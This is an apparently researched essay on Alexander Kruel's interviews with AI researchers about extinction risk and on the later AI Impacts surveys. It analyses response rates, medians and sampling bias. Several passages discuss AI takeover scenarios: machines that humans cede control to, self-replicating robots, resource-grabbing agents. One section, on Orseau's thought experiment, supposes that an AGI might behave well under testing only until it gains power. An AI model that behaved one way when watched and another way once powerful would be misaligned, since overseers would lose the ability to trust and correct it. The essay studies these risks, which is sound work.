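Uther answered the extinction question by separating intelligence from motivation. He wrote that most researchers were building tools that work out how to do a given task, and that tools make their users more powerful. He knew that automated weapons had already malfunctioned and killed people. But he did not expect anybody to build a system that would hunt down all humans, and he thought everyone else would quickly destroy any such system. He added that an off switch is easy to build. He thought the more likely problem was the sorcerer's apprentice, a machine that does what somebody asked and doesn't stop. This worried him less because such a machine isn't trying to hurt anyone. Readers replied that the apprentice was exactly what they feared.

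Uther's most interesting argument was about self-improvement. He asked whether a research lab with 50 people has more than human intelligence. If it doesn't, it isn't clear that AI ever will. If it does, labs should be able to design smarter labs, which design still smarter ones, so why don't we see runaway improvement? Uther didn't resolve the puzzle, but he allowed that we might already be in the middle of a "research lab singularity".

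That argument has some merit, because labs do produce computers and methods that make later labs more productive. But a lab can't copy its best researcher overnight, and training a replacement takes decades. By contrast, Hall said in answer to another question that one could get beyond human-level AI by making 20,000 copies of it and organising them as Google or Apple, at which point the difficulty is "economic, not technical". So the slow growth of human labs is only weak evidence about how fast a lab made of software would improve.

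Uther also doubted that an AI could become socially skilled by thinking alone. There was no mathematical model of people to load into it, he argued, so it would have to learn by interacting with them. He wrote that talking to everyone on the planet at once would speed this up but would be "tricky to organise", though chatbot companies have since done something close to this.

### Aeroplanes, babies and proof

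Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, compared making an AI provably friendly to making an aeroplane provably safe or a baby provably ethical. He asked what would have happened if somebody had required such a proof from the Wright brothers before they built anything. He argued that an AI that learns will be shaped by its experience as well as its design, so people "have to educate an AI to become friendly". Hall said more bluntly that demanding a proof was like forbidding all births until somebody could prove from a baby's DNA that it would never sin.

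They were right about proof in the strict sense, and Stan Franklin, Korb and Pape said much the same. A proof covers a mathematical model, and nobody has a complete model of the world that a learning machine will meet. One reader suggested a more modest standard, proving from DNA that somebody isn't a sociopath, and claimed this was already possible. When pressed for evidence, readers could cite only a gene variant associated with antisocial personality disorder, which is far from enough for a diagnosis.

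The modest standard is still the right idea, and aeroplanes are a better example of it than babies. Nobody can prove an airliner safe, but regulators expect manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In the fourth post, Orseau proposed an equivalent for AI. He thought a "provably friendly" AI was probably unattainable, and suggested a "provably epsilon-friendly" one, whose chance of not always being friendly is below some tiny number ε. He was unsure that anyone could achieve even this.

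How tiny ε has to be depends on how many AIs there are. If N of them might go wrong independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

For a thousand AIs with ε at one in a thousand, that is about 63%. Hall's 20,000 copies, however, would share any fault in the design, so the chance of trouble might stay at one in a thousand, but all 20,000 could fail together.

The comparison with children also leaves out why people can reasonably have them without a proof. Parents know from billions of earlier cases how most children turn out, and a child stays weaker than the surrounding adults long enough to be corrected. Education works partly because children are born wanting approval. A crocodile raised the same way would not become ethical, so the designers of an AI would first have to build in whatever makes education work. And when an early aeroplane crashed, it killed a few people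 and the survivors learned from it, whereas the people Kruel was reading feared a machine whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from. Wang didn't believe in such a machine, since he expected AI never to become completely uncontrollable. If he was right, educating it is a sensible plan, but the comparison only works for people who already agree with him about control.

Wang also refused to give a probability of extinction. He wrote that the word "probability" made no sense here unless one dropped "all of its mathematical meaning". This fits his research, since he had designed a reasoning system that doesn't use probability theory. But it is harder to reconcile with the 10%, 50% and 90% dates he had given Kruel a few questions earlier, though only "very roughly". He accepted that AI could lead to extinction but did not think this a reason to stop, because physics, chemistry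 and biology could too. He asked whether humanity would be better off without fire, a question people can ask because they survived it. He also wanted decisions to be based on predicted consequences, which seems hard to do without at least a rough idea of how likely the worst one is.

### Losing control without dying out

Three people in the fourth post expected machines to displace humanity, and their figures for extinction range from about 1% to 95%.

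Gacs, who worked on the theory of computation and information, put the chance of extinction near 1%. He thought people might become irrelevant, but that eradicating them completely would then be unimportant. He did expect people to lose control, and explained how with a parable he had thought up almost forty years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union go to war and consult their advanced computers. The Soviet computer advises dropping the first bomb on the Kremlin, and the American one advises dropping it on the Pentagon. The Americans have enough common sense left to ignore the advice, but the Soviets obey and win, because both computers were right. Machines rule from then on.

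In this story, people hand over decisions to machines that never rebel, because those who do so beat those who don't. Gacs thought this was already happening a little every day. He called making AI provably friendly an impossible task, because there was no separate thing called AI that a government could contain the way it contains dangerous bacteria in a laboratory. The parable describes a danger that an off switch can't remove, since people who switch their machines off lose to those who leave them on. It doesn't show that competition always favours the side that obeys its computer, because machines also give bad advice, and a country that bombed its own capital on bad advice would lose.

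Dyer, who had spent his career getting computers to understand language, put the probability of humans losing their dominance at 100%. He thought that any civilisation that avoids destroying itself eventually builds artificial versions of its own intelligence, and needs them for space travel. He was 99.99% sure that if a flying saucer ever landed, something synthetic would step out. He thought humans would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some. In his view, the danger begins when robots can replicate. People can shut down a robot factory as long as they control its energy and materials, but robots that can leave and found a new factory, as bees leave a hive to start another, are much harder to stop.

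Loveland, a retired professor known for work on automated theorem proving, answered "Ultimately 95%" and explained that he meant "generalized evolution" as well as bad AI. He expected artificial minds to succeed human ones, quickly or slowly, so in this sense "all AI is badly done AI". His figure is one of the highest anyone gave Kruel, but he didn't mean it as a warning. He believed that people were safe from an AI takeover for the rest of the century, and he hoped that humanity would last long enough to evolve into another kind of intelligence or be taken over by one. Kruel had asked him the old question, which set no time limit. If the question had been about the next hundred years, Loveland would presumably have given a very low number.

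### A knowledge-seeking machine and a button in the woods

Özkural, a computer scientist then working on his PhD, saw no reason to build a dangerous machine. He said a "God-level intelligence" could be an ordinary program that solves scientific problems on demand, with no robot body and no power to act on its own. He asked whether anybody wanted a bartender who could solve problems in general relativity while cleaning glasses. A reader replied that keeping a person in the loop is often too slow, which is why many machines were already partly autonomous.

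Özkural was much more worried about autonomous agents. One designed to learn as much as possible about the world would need more computing power and equipment to keep learning, so it might assimilate the solar system and then move on to the neighbouring stars. Pat Hayes had described a rather similar machine, an unworldly thinker, as harmless. Özkural thought the mistake was to give an agent any single, unlimited objective centred on itself. Even a benevolent agent might decide to scan humanity and archive it for later use. He declined to give a probability because it depended entirely on the objective.

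Özkural was more sceptical about explosive self-improvement, though he admired the theory behind it. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, had described a feedback loop in which AIs design faster computers and then think faster on them. If computing speed doubles in 18 months, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next, the doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on. These times add up to 36 months, by which point speed would be infinite. Özkural noted that physical limits prevent this. He also argued that an exponential increase in speed may bring only a linear increase in intelligence. There are 2^n possible programs n bits long, so a machine that searches through all of them needs twice the computing power for each extra bit. Running it a thousand times faster lets it search programs about ten bits longer.

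That holds for blind search, but a better search method could gain far more than ten bits. Speed alone would also matter. A machine that thinks no more deeply than a person, but a thousand times faster, would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

Orseau, who worked on the theory of AGI, described a thought experiment about power. You are walking in the woods, five hours from your car, and a dirty, foul-mouthed stranger follows you and won't stop poking you. He is stronger than you, so you don't want a fight. In your pocket is a box with a button that would make him vanish painlessly, without witnesses or legal trouble. Orseau suspected that most people would be highly tempted to press it, but that the same people would more firmly refuse to use a gun. He concluded that morality may depend on how much power a person has. An AGI could have a great deal of power without being cleverer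 than people, since it could copy itself, restore itself from backups and send emails in anybody's name.

The story exposes a problem with Orseau's own safety measures. He hoped that people would test an AGI under stressful conditions before releasing it, and thought that one which turned hostile only when its life was at stake could be treated as an ally. But people would be testing the AGI while it was weak, and it might behave well only until it gained power, like the walker in the woods before he finds the button. The alliance might then end because the AGI no longer needed people. Orseau's claim that the risk depended on preparation is more convincing. He said it might be high if somebody built a human-level AGI immediately, when people would be too excited to be careful ("hey look, it can drive the tank"), and low if a cruder version came first and frightened researchers into working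 on safety.

### Two people who ruled the danger out

Loosemore gave the earliest dates in the post, and he was nearly certain that a well-built AGI would soon improve itself to vastly superhuman ability. He also called research on friendliness "absolutely essential". He gave no probability of extinction because he thought the question described something impossible. He believed that a design with unstable motivation would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that a design modelled closely on human thinking could be made safe fairly easily. His reassurance therefore depends entirely on the claim that unsafe designs don't work. Anyone who shared his other beliefs but gave that claim only a 90% chance would have to consider the danger large and close.

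Anderson, who ran a small company researching AI, wrote 0.00%. One reader objected that he would give a higher probability even to the universe having been created 6,000 years ago. Another supposed that she had rounded to two decimal places, which would mean any probability under 1 in 20,000. Anderson argued that the world is too complex to predict, so every intelligence makes mistakes, and more processing power helps less than people expect. She said that people could unplug an AI that makes mistakes "sooner or later", and that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always deal with the latest model.

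But people make mistakes as well, and "later" may be too late. Her pitchfork army would probably win if AI improved a little each year and last year's models stayed on the human side. It might lose if one year's advance were very large, or if the old models shared the new one's fault. She was bolder than most about dates, putting a 50% chance on a program understanding language like a 14-year-old by 2018, and 90% by 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though it's unclear whether it understood language in Anderson's sense.

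Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University and gave some of the latest dates, was the only respondent in the fourth post to say that research "may need to cease" without a good case that the machine would be safe. But he said no project was near success, and he thought people had every prospect of building a well-behaved AI if they could build one at all. Tromp, an expert on the game of go, saw little risk as long as computers only assisted the people in charge. He had won a $1,000 bet by beating a go program in late 2010 but lost to a stronger one in early 2012, and one reader counted that near miss as modest evidence for his other forecasts.

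### The interviews on Kruel's own site

Kruel published interviews with eight more people on his own site. John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson were AI researchers, Randal Koene worked on copying brains into computers, and Alexey Potapov was part of AIDEUS, an AGI project. The others were Larry Wasserman, Timothy Gowers, the cognitive scientist Mark Changizi, and Matt Mahoney, who worked on data compression.

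Thórisson was an especially relevant person to ask because he had built a system that changes itself. According to MIRI's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), his program AERA expands its abilities by reconfiguring itself, and it learned to take part in a spoken interview by observing people in a television-style one. Kruel had set out to raise awareness of the risks of AI, but Thórisson's institute in Iceland, IIIM, used his joint interview with Laird to reassure people. Its announcement, *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, describes the interview as having "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI" and gives no figures.

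### Did the new wording help?

The first reader to comment on the third post thought that dropping "human-level" had improved the answers "a lot". Uther's reaction is the best evidence of this, because he saw both versions of the questions. He called the old ones poorly specified and complained repeatedly that he didn't know what "human level" meant. When Kruel asked him about automated science instead, he called it "a much clearer question" and answered at length.

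Kruel also rewrote the question about provable friendliness. After a reader told him that it carried little information, he asked instead how important it was to research the risks before building a self-modifying AI. In the fourth post, Gacs, Özkural, Orseau and Loosemore answered the old version, and three of them discussed whether friendliness could be proved or guaranteed. Korb, Tromp, Dyer and Anderson answered the new one. They wrote about when AI would be dangerous and how much that mattered, and none of their answers to it mentioned proof. The groups are tiny, but the difference is what one would expect from the change in wording.

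The increase in people giving all three dates for human-level AI is harder to attribute to the rewritten questions. Across the four group posts, leaving out Bundy and the anonymous replies, ten people answered the extinction question in its old form and eleven in its new one. Three of the ten gave all three dates, compared with seven of the eleven. But six of those seven worked on AGI or wrote books about it, and such people tend to have dates ready. Kruel had been finding people partly by searching for terms such as AIXI. Among the other five who had the new questions, only Korb gave all three dates, so the difference probably comes from whom Kruel asked.

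The new wording of the extinction question drew fewer figures. Five of the ten researchers who answered the old wording gave one, counting Hayes's "zero". Of the eleven who answered the new wording, two did, Gacs and Anderson, or three counting Cohen's "near zero". The clearer description of what the AI could do didn't make researchers more willing to estimate the chance that it would kill everybody, and the figures they gave were as low as most of the earlier ones. Korb had objected to both the word "provably" and the question's missing time limit. After Korb replied, Kruel added "within 100 years" but kept "not provably non-dangerous", which still appears in LessWrong's copy of the final set.

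A reader of the third post had proposed a more thorough revision, in which Kruel would ask how likely a scenario's assumptions were and then, separately, what would follow if they held. The same reader wanted the question about friendliness made hypothetical. Kruel objected that if he asked people to suppose a dangerous AI and say how important it was to make it safe, they would reply, "How important is your life to you?" That is a fair objection to a hypothetical that assumes the danger, but it doesn't apply to splitting the probabilities, which would have helped with several of the answers he later published. Loosemore, for instance, could have said that an AI with unprovable motives had almost no chance of becoming intelligent enough to improve itself, and then said what he would expect it to do if he was wrong.

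## Refusals, silence and the spread of answers

The first group post ends with eleven short replies from researchers who would not answer Kruel's questions or would not let him publish their answers. He withheld their names and numbered them Expert 1 to Expert 11. None of the printed replies gives a probability of extinction, and they outnumber the named answers in that post by almost four to one.

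### Reasons for saying no

Three of the eleven said that the subject was outside their expertise. One was "a roboticist and not a futurist", and another referred Kruel to a colleague. The third, Expert 4, supported asking experts for probabilities, but only experts who knew the subject, and claimed not to be one, though the reply added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming".

Expert 4 probably had an opinion but didn't think it was worth publishing. Brandon Rohrer also had only guesses, but he sent them. By their own accounts the two knew about equally little, yet every count of the answers includes Rohrer and leaves out Expert 4. Whether someone gave a number depended partly on how they felt about guessing in public.

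Two others thought the questions needed more than a short answer. One found it too hard to qualify comments in an email. The other said a reply would require "a little essay", and warned Kruel that any simple answers he got would probably be "confusing or confused".

Another two thought they could give no useful answer. One of them, Expert 3, expected machines to reach human level in one ability after another, as they already had in some, so there would be no single event to date. Expert 3 also doubted that a human-level AI would quickly make itself smarter, since many humans had worked on AI for years without producing the equivalent of one person. That is good evidence that the first human-level AI is hard to build, but weaker evidence about the next one, because a human-level AI would have a working design to study, which human researchers never had.

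Of the remaining four, one had sold a company to a larger one whose policies ruled out such interviews. Another did not feel comfortable answering in public, and a third wrote only "sorry no reply for such questions". The fourth, Expert 11, regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time. Expert 11 thought that the field was at an impasse and needed somebody like Newton or Einstein, and that until then technology might get very good at predicting which films people want to watch.

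Expert 11 may have refused out of quiet scepticism. But a refusal based on an employer's policy is not evidence of what the employee believes, and views that people will share only in a bar could be either more alarming or more dismissive than what they say in public.

Kruel had run into the same reluctance at the start. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, which he posted five days after asking LessWrong for help with his first email, he reported that most of the experts he had written to had not responded. A few had answered but asked him not to publish, and he paraphrased four replies without names:

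- The Singularity Institute's people were thoughtful and well-meaning but naive about the nature of human thinking.
- Some people held much stronger opinions on the subject than anyone's knowledge justified.
- The biggest risk was that people would come to depend on AI and lose their own mental abilities, as they were already losing the ability to read maps because of GPS.
- The risks had to be taken seriously, and an AI could in principle take over the world, but AI was no threat yet and humanity was much more likely to destroy itself in some other way.

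The last of these uses nearly the same words as Kruel's draft to Minsky, in which he asked whether risks from AI "have to be taken very seriously". The expert may have been agreeing with an early version of the email, or Kruel may have paraphrased the answer in his own words. Kruel's impression of what experts thought rested partly on answers he did not publish.

### Minsky, and an unknown number of others

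Marvin Minsky is missing from the series. When a reader asked Kruel whether he planned to write to Minsky, Kruel replied that Minsky was the first person he had written to and had never answered. This silence does not show that Minsky had no interest in the problem. The textbook that Kruel quoted in his draft credits Minsky with the idea that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers. Minsky had thought of this danger before the Singularity Institute existed.

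Kruel never published the number of people he asked, so we don't know how many others are missing. In the second group post he said he was also writing to teams such as the one behind IBM's Watson, organisations such as DARPA (the American military's research agency) and various companies. Some hadn't replied yet, and he still had others to write to. LessWrong's list includes no interview with the Watson team or DARPA.

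He explained under the fourth group post how he chose people. He wrote to anyone who was famous, was listed on Wikipedia, had written papers, came up in searches for terms such as "reinforcement learning", or was suggested by readers, and to everyone those people linked to on their own websites. He added, with a wink, that he also took people who asked him to post their answers. He published every answer he had permission to publish, so he doesn't seem to have picked among the replies. But following links tends to turn up colleagues of people already on the list, and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Leo Pape worked in the same Swiss laboratory.

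The missing total matters because the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Suppose Kruel wrote to 200 people, 40 of whom put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If 4 of those 40 replied, and 32 of the other 160, he would have 36 interviews, 11% of them with worried people. If instead 16 of the same 40 replied, and 20 of the others, he would still have 36 interviews, but 44% of them would be with worried people. These numbers are invented, but nothing Kruel published rules out either pattern.

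### Three figures out of fourteen

The first group post is the only one where Kruel printed the refusals next to the answers, so readers can judge how much the refusals matter. It records 14 replies, in which three people gave a probability of extinction, all below 1%.

Somebody who looks only at the figures will conclude that 100% of the experts put the risk below 1%. This assumes that the other eleven would have answered like the first three. Without that assumption, the share of the 14 who would have said 1% or more can be anything from

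0 ÷ 14 = 0% to 11 ÷ 14 ≈ 79%.

The upper limit is implausible because it requires even Expert 11 to have seen a real danger. Counting Experts 3 and 11 as below 1% because they sounded sceptical lowers the limit to 9 in 14, or 64%. But both were sceptical about when human-level AI would arrive or how fast it would improve, whereas Kruel had asked how dangerous it would be if somebody built it. Someone who thinks AI needs another Einstein could still expect it to be dangerous once built.

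These limits also leave out everyone who never wrote back. If most people ignored this batch of emails, as they had in June 2011, the 14 were fewer than half of those he asked, so he asked at least 29. The upper limit for 29 people would be 26 in 29, or 90%.

### All the answers on LessWrong

The table covers the 28 people whose interviews Kruel posted on LessWrong. The other eight, in what Gyrodiot lists as "extra interviews", appeared only on his own site. The wordings are numbered in the order in which Kruel introduced them:

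1. "us being wiped out by badly done AI"
2. "negative" consequences of badly done AI
3. human extinction, given badly done AI
4. human extinction *by AI*, given a self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe
5. the same, within 100 years

Kruel added the time limit after Kevin Korb had replied, but the fourth group post prints the limit for everybody, so it isn't clear which of the others in that post had seen it.

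| Respondent | Field | Wording | Number | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loveland | Theorem proving | 3 | 95% | "Ultimately", and not only through AI |
| Legg | AGI | 2 | 5%, 50% | "Maybe", for both |
| Gacs | Theory of computation | 4 or 5 | Near 1% | |
| Rohrer | Engineering | 3 | Under 1% | A guess |
| Finin | Computer science | 3 | 0.1% | |
| Demski | AGI | 3 | 0.1% | "very rough" |
| Nilsson | AI | 3 | 0.01% | This century only |
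| Anderson | AGI | 4 or 5 | 0.00% | |
| Carrier | History, philosophy | 3 | Under 10^-20 | Over 90% for voluntary replacement |
| Hayes | AI | 3 | 0 | "ludicrous" |
| Littman | Reinforcement learning | 3 | None | "epsilon" |
| Cohen | AI | 4 | None | "near zero" |
| Franklin | AGI | 1 | None | "tiny" |
| Levesque | AI | 3 | None | "Low" |
| Schmidhuber | AGI | 1 | None | "Low for the next few months" |
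| Orseau | AGI | 4 or 5 | None | "pretty low", with precautions |
| Hall | AGI | 4 | None | "unlikely but not inconceivable" |
| Bentley | Computer science | 3 | None | Less likely than a takeover by "your pot plant" |
| Tromp | Algorithms, games | 4 or 5 | None | Not in his lifetime |
| Uther | AI | 3 | None | Doubts that anyone would build a "Skynet" |
| Plaisted | Computer science | 3 | None | Expects safeguards |
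| Korb | Machine learning | 4 | None | "every prospect" of a well-behaved AI |
| Pape | Machine learning, robotics | 3 | None | "not impossible" |
| Wang | AGI | 4 | None | Possible, but rejects "probability" |
| Dyer | Language understanding | 4 or 5 | None | Up to our "robot masters" |
| Özkural | AGI | 4 or 5 | None | Depends on the AI's objective |
| Loosemore | AGI | 4 or 5 | None | Rejects the premises |
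| Bundy | AI | Not stated | None | Questions the assumptions |

Ten of the 28 gave a number. If Rohrer's "under 1%" counts as 1%, the median of the ten is 0.1%. The mean is between 10% and 15%, depending on which of Shane Legg's two figures is used. Donald Loveland's 95% accounts for 9.5 percentage points of that mean. Without his answer, the mean falls to between 0.8% and 5.8%, while the median remains 0.1%.

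Loveland and Richard Carrier are near opposite ends of the list, but they expected fairly similar outcomes. Both thought that some kind of artificial successor would probably replace people. Loveland counted this as extinction, while Carrier's figure covers only AI killing everyone against their will. Both belong at the top if replacement counts as extinction. Otherwise, Carrier stays near zero, Loveland gave no applicable figure, and Legg is the only person in the series clearly above 1%.

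The verbal answers are harder to convert into probabilities. In the early 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Hector Levesque's answer, "Low", could cover a proportionally much wider range, perhaps from one in a million to one in twenty.

### Did mainstream researchers think the risk negligible?

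Ten people in the table worked on AGI or wrote mainly about it, though Stan Franklin is a borderline case. Without those ten and Carrier, the historian, 17 people remain who could loosely be called mainstream. Six of the 17 gave a figure, and five of those put extinction at about 1% or less. The sixth, Loveland, gave a higher figure but had something else in mind.

By the same calculation as before, between 1 and 12 of the 17 (6% to 71%) would have given a figure above 1% if pressed for a number. Counting "epsilon", "near zero" and "Low" as 1% or less reduces the upper limit to 9 in 17, still just over half. But that requires all eight of the others to have had a figure above 1% in mind, and it seems unlikely that Peter Bentley, for example, was thinking of 5%. Most of these 17 probably thought the risk was low.

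Not every researcher who gave a low estimate thought the risk was negligible. Hayes did call the actual risks "negligible", and Bentley saw "no real risk" for a very long time to come. Nils Nilsson gave one of the lowest figures in the series but still wanted more work on safety, so he didn't think the risk was small enough to neglect. Paul Cohen's "near zero" is good evidence that he wasn't worried in 2012, but his reasons were mostly about how far off advanced AI was rather than how dangerous it would be.

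Some respondents had seen other researchers' answers before sending their own. Rohrer told Kruel that he had enjoyed reading the earlier responses, and Bentley wrote, "I agree with Pat Hayes on this subject." Hayes's "zero" and Bentley's dismissal are therefore not independent opinions. The influence can't have been overwhelming, since Legg's "maybe 50%" had been public for months and nobody in the first two group posts came close to it. But reading several unworried answers from well-known colleagues would make it easier to send a similar one.

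None of this can be extended to AI researchers in general. The reader who defended the series under *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* called it "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission". That makes the lack of replies more damaging, because a survey of attitudes depends on a representative sample.

### Had most of them never thought about it?

Some readers suspected that the experts were confident because the danger was new to them. Kruel never asked the experts whether they had thought about it before he wrote to them, but many mentioned that they had.

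Michael Littman complained that after every demonstration of a learning robot, somebody asked whether the robot was the first step towards Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compared the question to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife, and said it ended all useful discussion of the research. Alan Bundy had debated the worry in public, and David Plaisted had wondered about it for a long time. Peter Gacs had invented his parable about the superpowers' computers almost forty years earlier. Nilsson named five people working on machine ethics. One respondent, whom Kruel quoted anonymously, was surprised not to be asked about paperclips, a reference to LessWrong's standard example of an AI that turns everything into them.

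Many of the respondents had considered the scenario from films, in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers. William Uther and Bentley both argued against it. Several respondents seem not to have come across the Singularity Institute's argument about an indifferent machine, or not to have recognised it in Kruel's questions. Loveland had been retired for ten years and had not heard of Marcus Hutter's work until the email arrived.

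The question about awareness comes closest to testing the claim. Ten people in the group posts answered the old version of the questions, which included this one. Four of them, Nilsson, Plaisted, Levesque and Loveland, called awareness of the risks low or too low. The other six saw no shortage. Rohrer thought awareness was already high, and Pape thought that films, and scientists who oversold their work, had led people to overestimate the risk. Levesque wasn't complaining when he called awareness low, since he added that the technology was well behind earlier predictions and that concern was low for the same reason.

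Schmidhuber gave the most direct description of the field. He said some AI researchers were interested in the risks, "but most don't think it's relevant right now." This is one man's impression, but it fits the replies, as most respondents knew about the worry and had put it aside as premature. Those who never answered may well have thought about it less, since people with no views on a subject have little reason to reply to a stranger's email about it.

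### Did people working on AGI give higher figures?

Only three of the ten AGI people in the table gave a number. Legg, who was building AGI, gave the highest figure of anyone who was talking about a catastrophe, but Abram Demski gave 0.1% and Monica Anderson gave 0.00%.

Pairing each of these three AGI researchers with each of the six mainstream researchers who gave a number makes 18 pairs. If the two groups held the same views, the AGI researcher should have the higher figure in about nine. Counting ties as half, the AGI researcher is higher in eight, or in nine if Rohrer's "under 1%" meant something below 0.1%. The table shows no sign of a difference between the groups, though with so few people a real one could easily be hidden.

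The two groups did differ sharply about dates. Eight AGI people gave a year by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI, or something close to it, and all eight years were between 2020 and 2032. Six mainstream researchers also gave one. The earliest was Nilsson's 2050, Littman said 2062, and the latest was Korb's 2200. Randomly shuffling the 14 dates between the groups would put all the AGI dates before all the mainstream ones about once in 3,000 tries.

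The researchers' own choices probably explain much of the clean split between the two groups. Somebody who expects AGI in 15 years has more reason to work on it than somebody who expects it in 2200. The split therefore doesn't show that working on AGI taught people anything about when it would arrive. Kruel's way of choosing people can't easily explain the split, because he searched for both groups by topic and reputation, not by forecast.

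It also might not have affected the extinction figures. From the second wording onwards, Kruel's formula asked people to assume that the AI already existed, so when they expected it to arrive shouldn't have affected their answer. Richard Loosemore gave the earliest dates but thought that dangerous designs would never work. Gacs expected people to keep joking about stupid machines for at least another 80 years, but he gave one of the highest figures in the table.

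## Later surveys and the respondents' later views

The most direct way to find out whether researchers changed their minds after 2013 would be to interview Kruel's respondents again. What they have done since is a poor substitute. Laurent Orseau, for example, went on to do safety research at DeepMind, which is consistent with his telling Kruel that the risk would be low if people prepared. But neither his job nor Shane Legg's signature on the 2023 statement can be converted into a probability. People who keep talking about extinction in public are also likely to be the ones who worry about it, so even a full collection of their statements would be little evidence of what the other respondents think.

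Surveys of much larger groups are better evidence about the field. But people were already arguing about what AI researchers believed before anyone had asked such a group about extinction.

### The dispute of 2015

By 2015 the press was reporting warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, none of whom was an AI researcher. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with a list of prominent researchers and their views. Krakovna (2015) summarised the list in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

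Alexander included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and respected scientists at big companies. They also had to have made several strong statements supporting some view about extreme risk from AI or a near-term "singularity", a runaway improvement in machine intelligence. Such a list can refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but it can't show how many are, because he chose people for what they had said. Kruel's list can't show how many are worried either, although he didn't choose people for what they had said.

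Alexander also argued that the two sides barely disagreed. The sceptics kept saying that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he thought the leaders of the worried side accepted both points. Both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem without causing a panic. Krakovna concluded that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into the risks is good.

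Similarly, several of Kruel's respondents wanted safety research without expecting a catastrophe. Agreement on such a small first step reveals little about how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts it at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 30% can both support hiring a few researchers. The agreement was also less widespread than Krakovna suggested. In a survey the following year, just under half of the researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority, and 12% wanted less, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

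### Four surveys of conference authors

That survey was the first of four by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace. Others, including Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had already polled AI experts, but AI Impacts contacted researchers who had recently published at the main machine learning conferences. It used NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023.

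AI Impacts has asked researchers about extinction in two ways. In every survey from 2016 to 2023, it asked them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 it added a direct question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

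| Fielded | Invited | Replied | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors | 352 (21%) | Extremely bad: median 5% |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | Extremely bad: median 5%, mean 14% |
| October 2023 | 18,459 authors with working addresses | 2,778 (15%) | Extremely bad: median 5%, mean 9%. Extinction or disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 addresses | 2,052 (10%) | Extinction or disempowerment: median 10%, mean 18.3% |

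*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The results of the 2024 survey did not come out until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

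The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high estimates. In 2024, when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the direct question, 26% of the researchers saw at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Many others put the risk at a few per cent or less, so neither the median nor the mean shows how widely the answers vary.

The median's rise from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 is mostly an effect of round numbers. People asked for a rough probability tend to write 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. Across the three versions of the question, that share was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, while the mean for the general version rose by only two points. Opinion may have shifted a little, but much less than the change in the median suggests.

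### Fixing the faults of the emails

Kruel wrote to whoever he could think of and never said how many people he contacted. AI Impacts started from about 21,800 names on published papers and found email addresses for 92% of them, so the population and the response rate are known. In 2023 it first offered $50 for a reply to one small random group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

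The invitations differed even more. Kruel put "possible risks from artificial intelligence" in his subject line, partly because he wanted researchers to come across the idea. AI Impacts described its topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It told people it would anonymise the results, whereas Kruel's respondents wrote under their own names for a forum that might mock them. AI Impacts also tested its new questions on AI researchers and students beforehand, while Kruel learned from his respondents that the phrase "human level" was confusing.

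A large sample doesn't solve the problem of non-response by itself. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version of the direct question gave 10% or more. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be

0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 7%.

Depending on how the people who did not respond would have answered, the share giving that answer could be anywhere from 7% to 92% (0.07 + 0.85). Those limits are no narrower than the ones for Kruel's replies, although AI Impacts had almost a hundred times as many respondents. The surveys are better because there is evidence that the people who ignored them were not very different from those who answered.

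Grace and her colleagues compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but seniority had little effect on the answers. People in academia and in industry gave the same median for extinction, 5%, so the shortage of industry respondents probably didn't distort it much. This comparison can't cover people who publish nothing. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies publish less and less at these conferences.

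In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, Grace considers whether worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. She looked only at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Hardly any of them can have taken the survey because of a passion for AI safety, and their median was also 5%. So safety enthusiasts can't account for the median, though they may still raise the mean.

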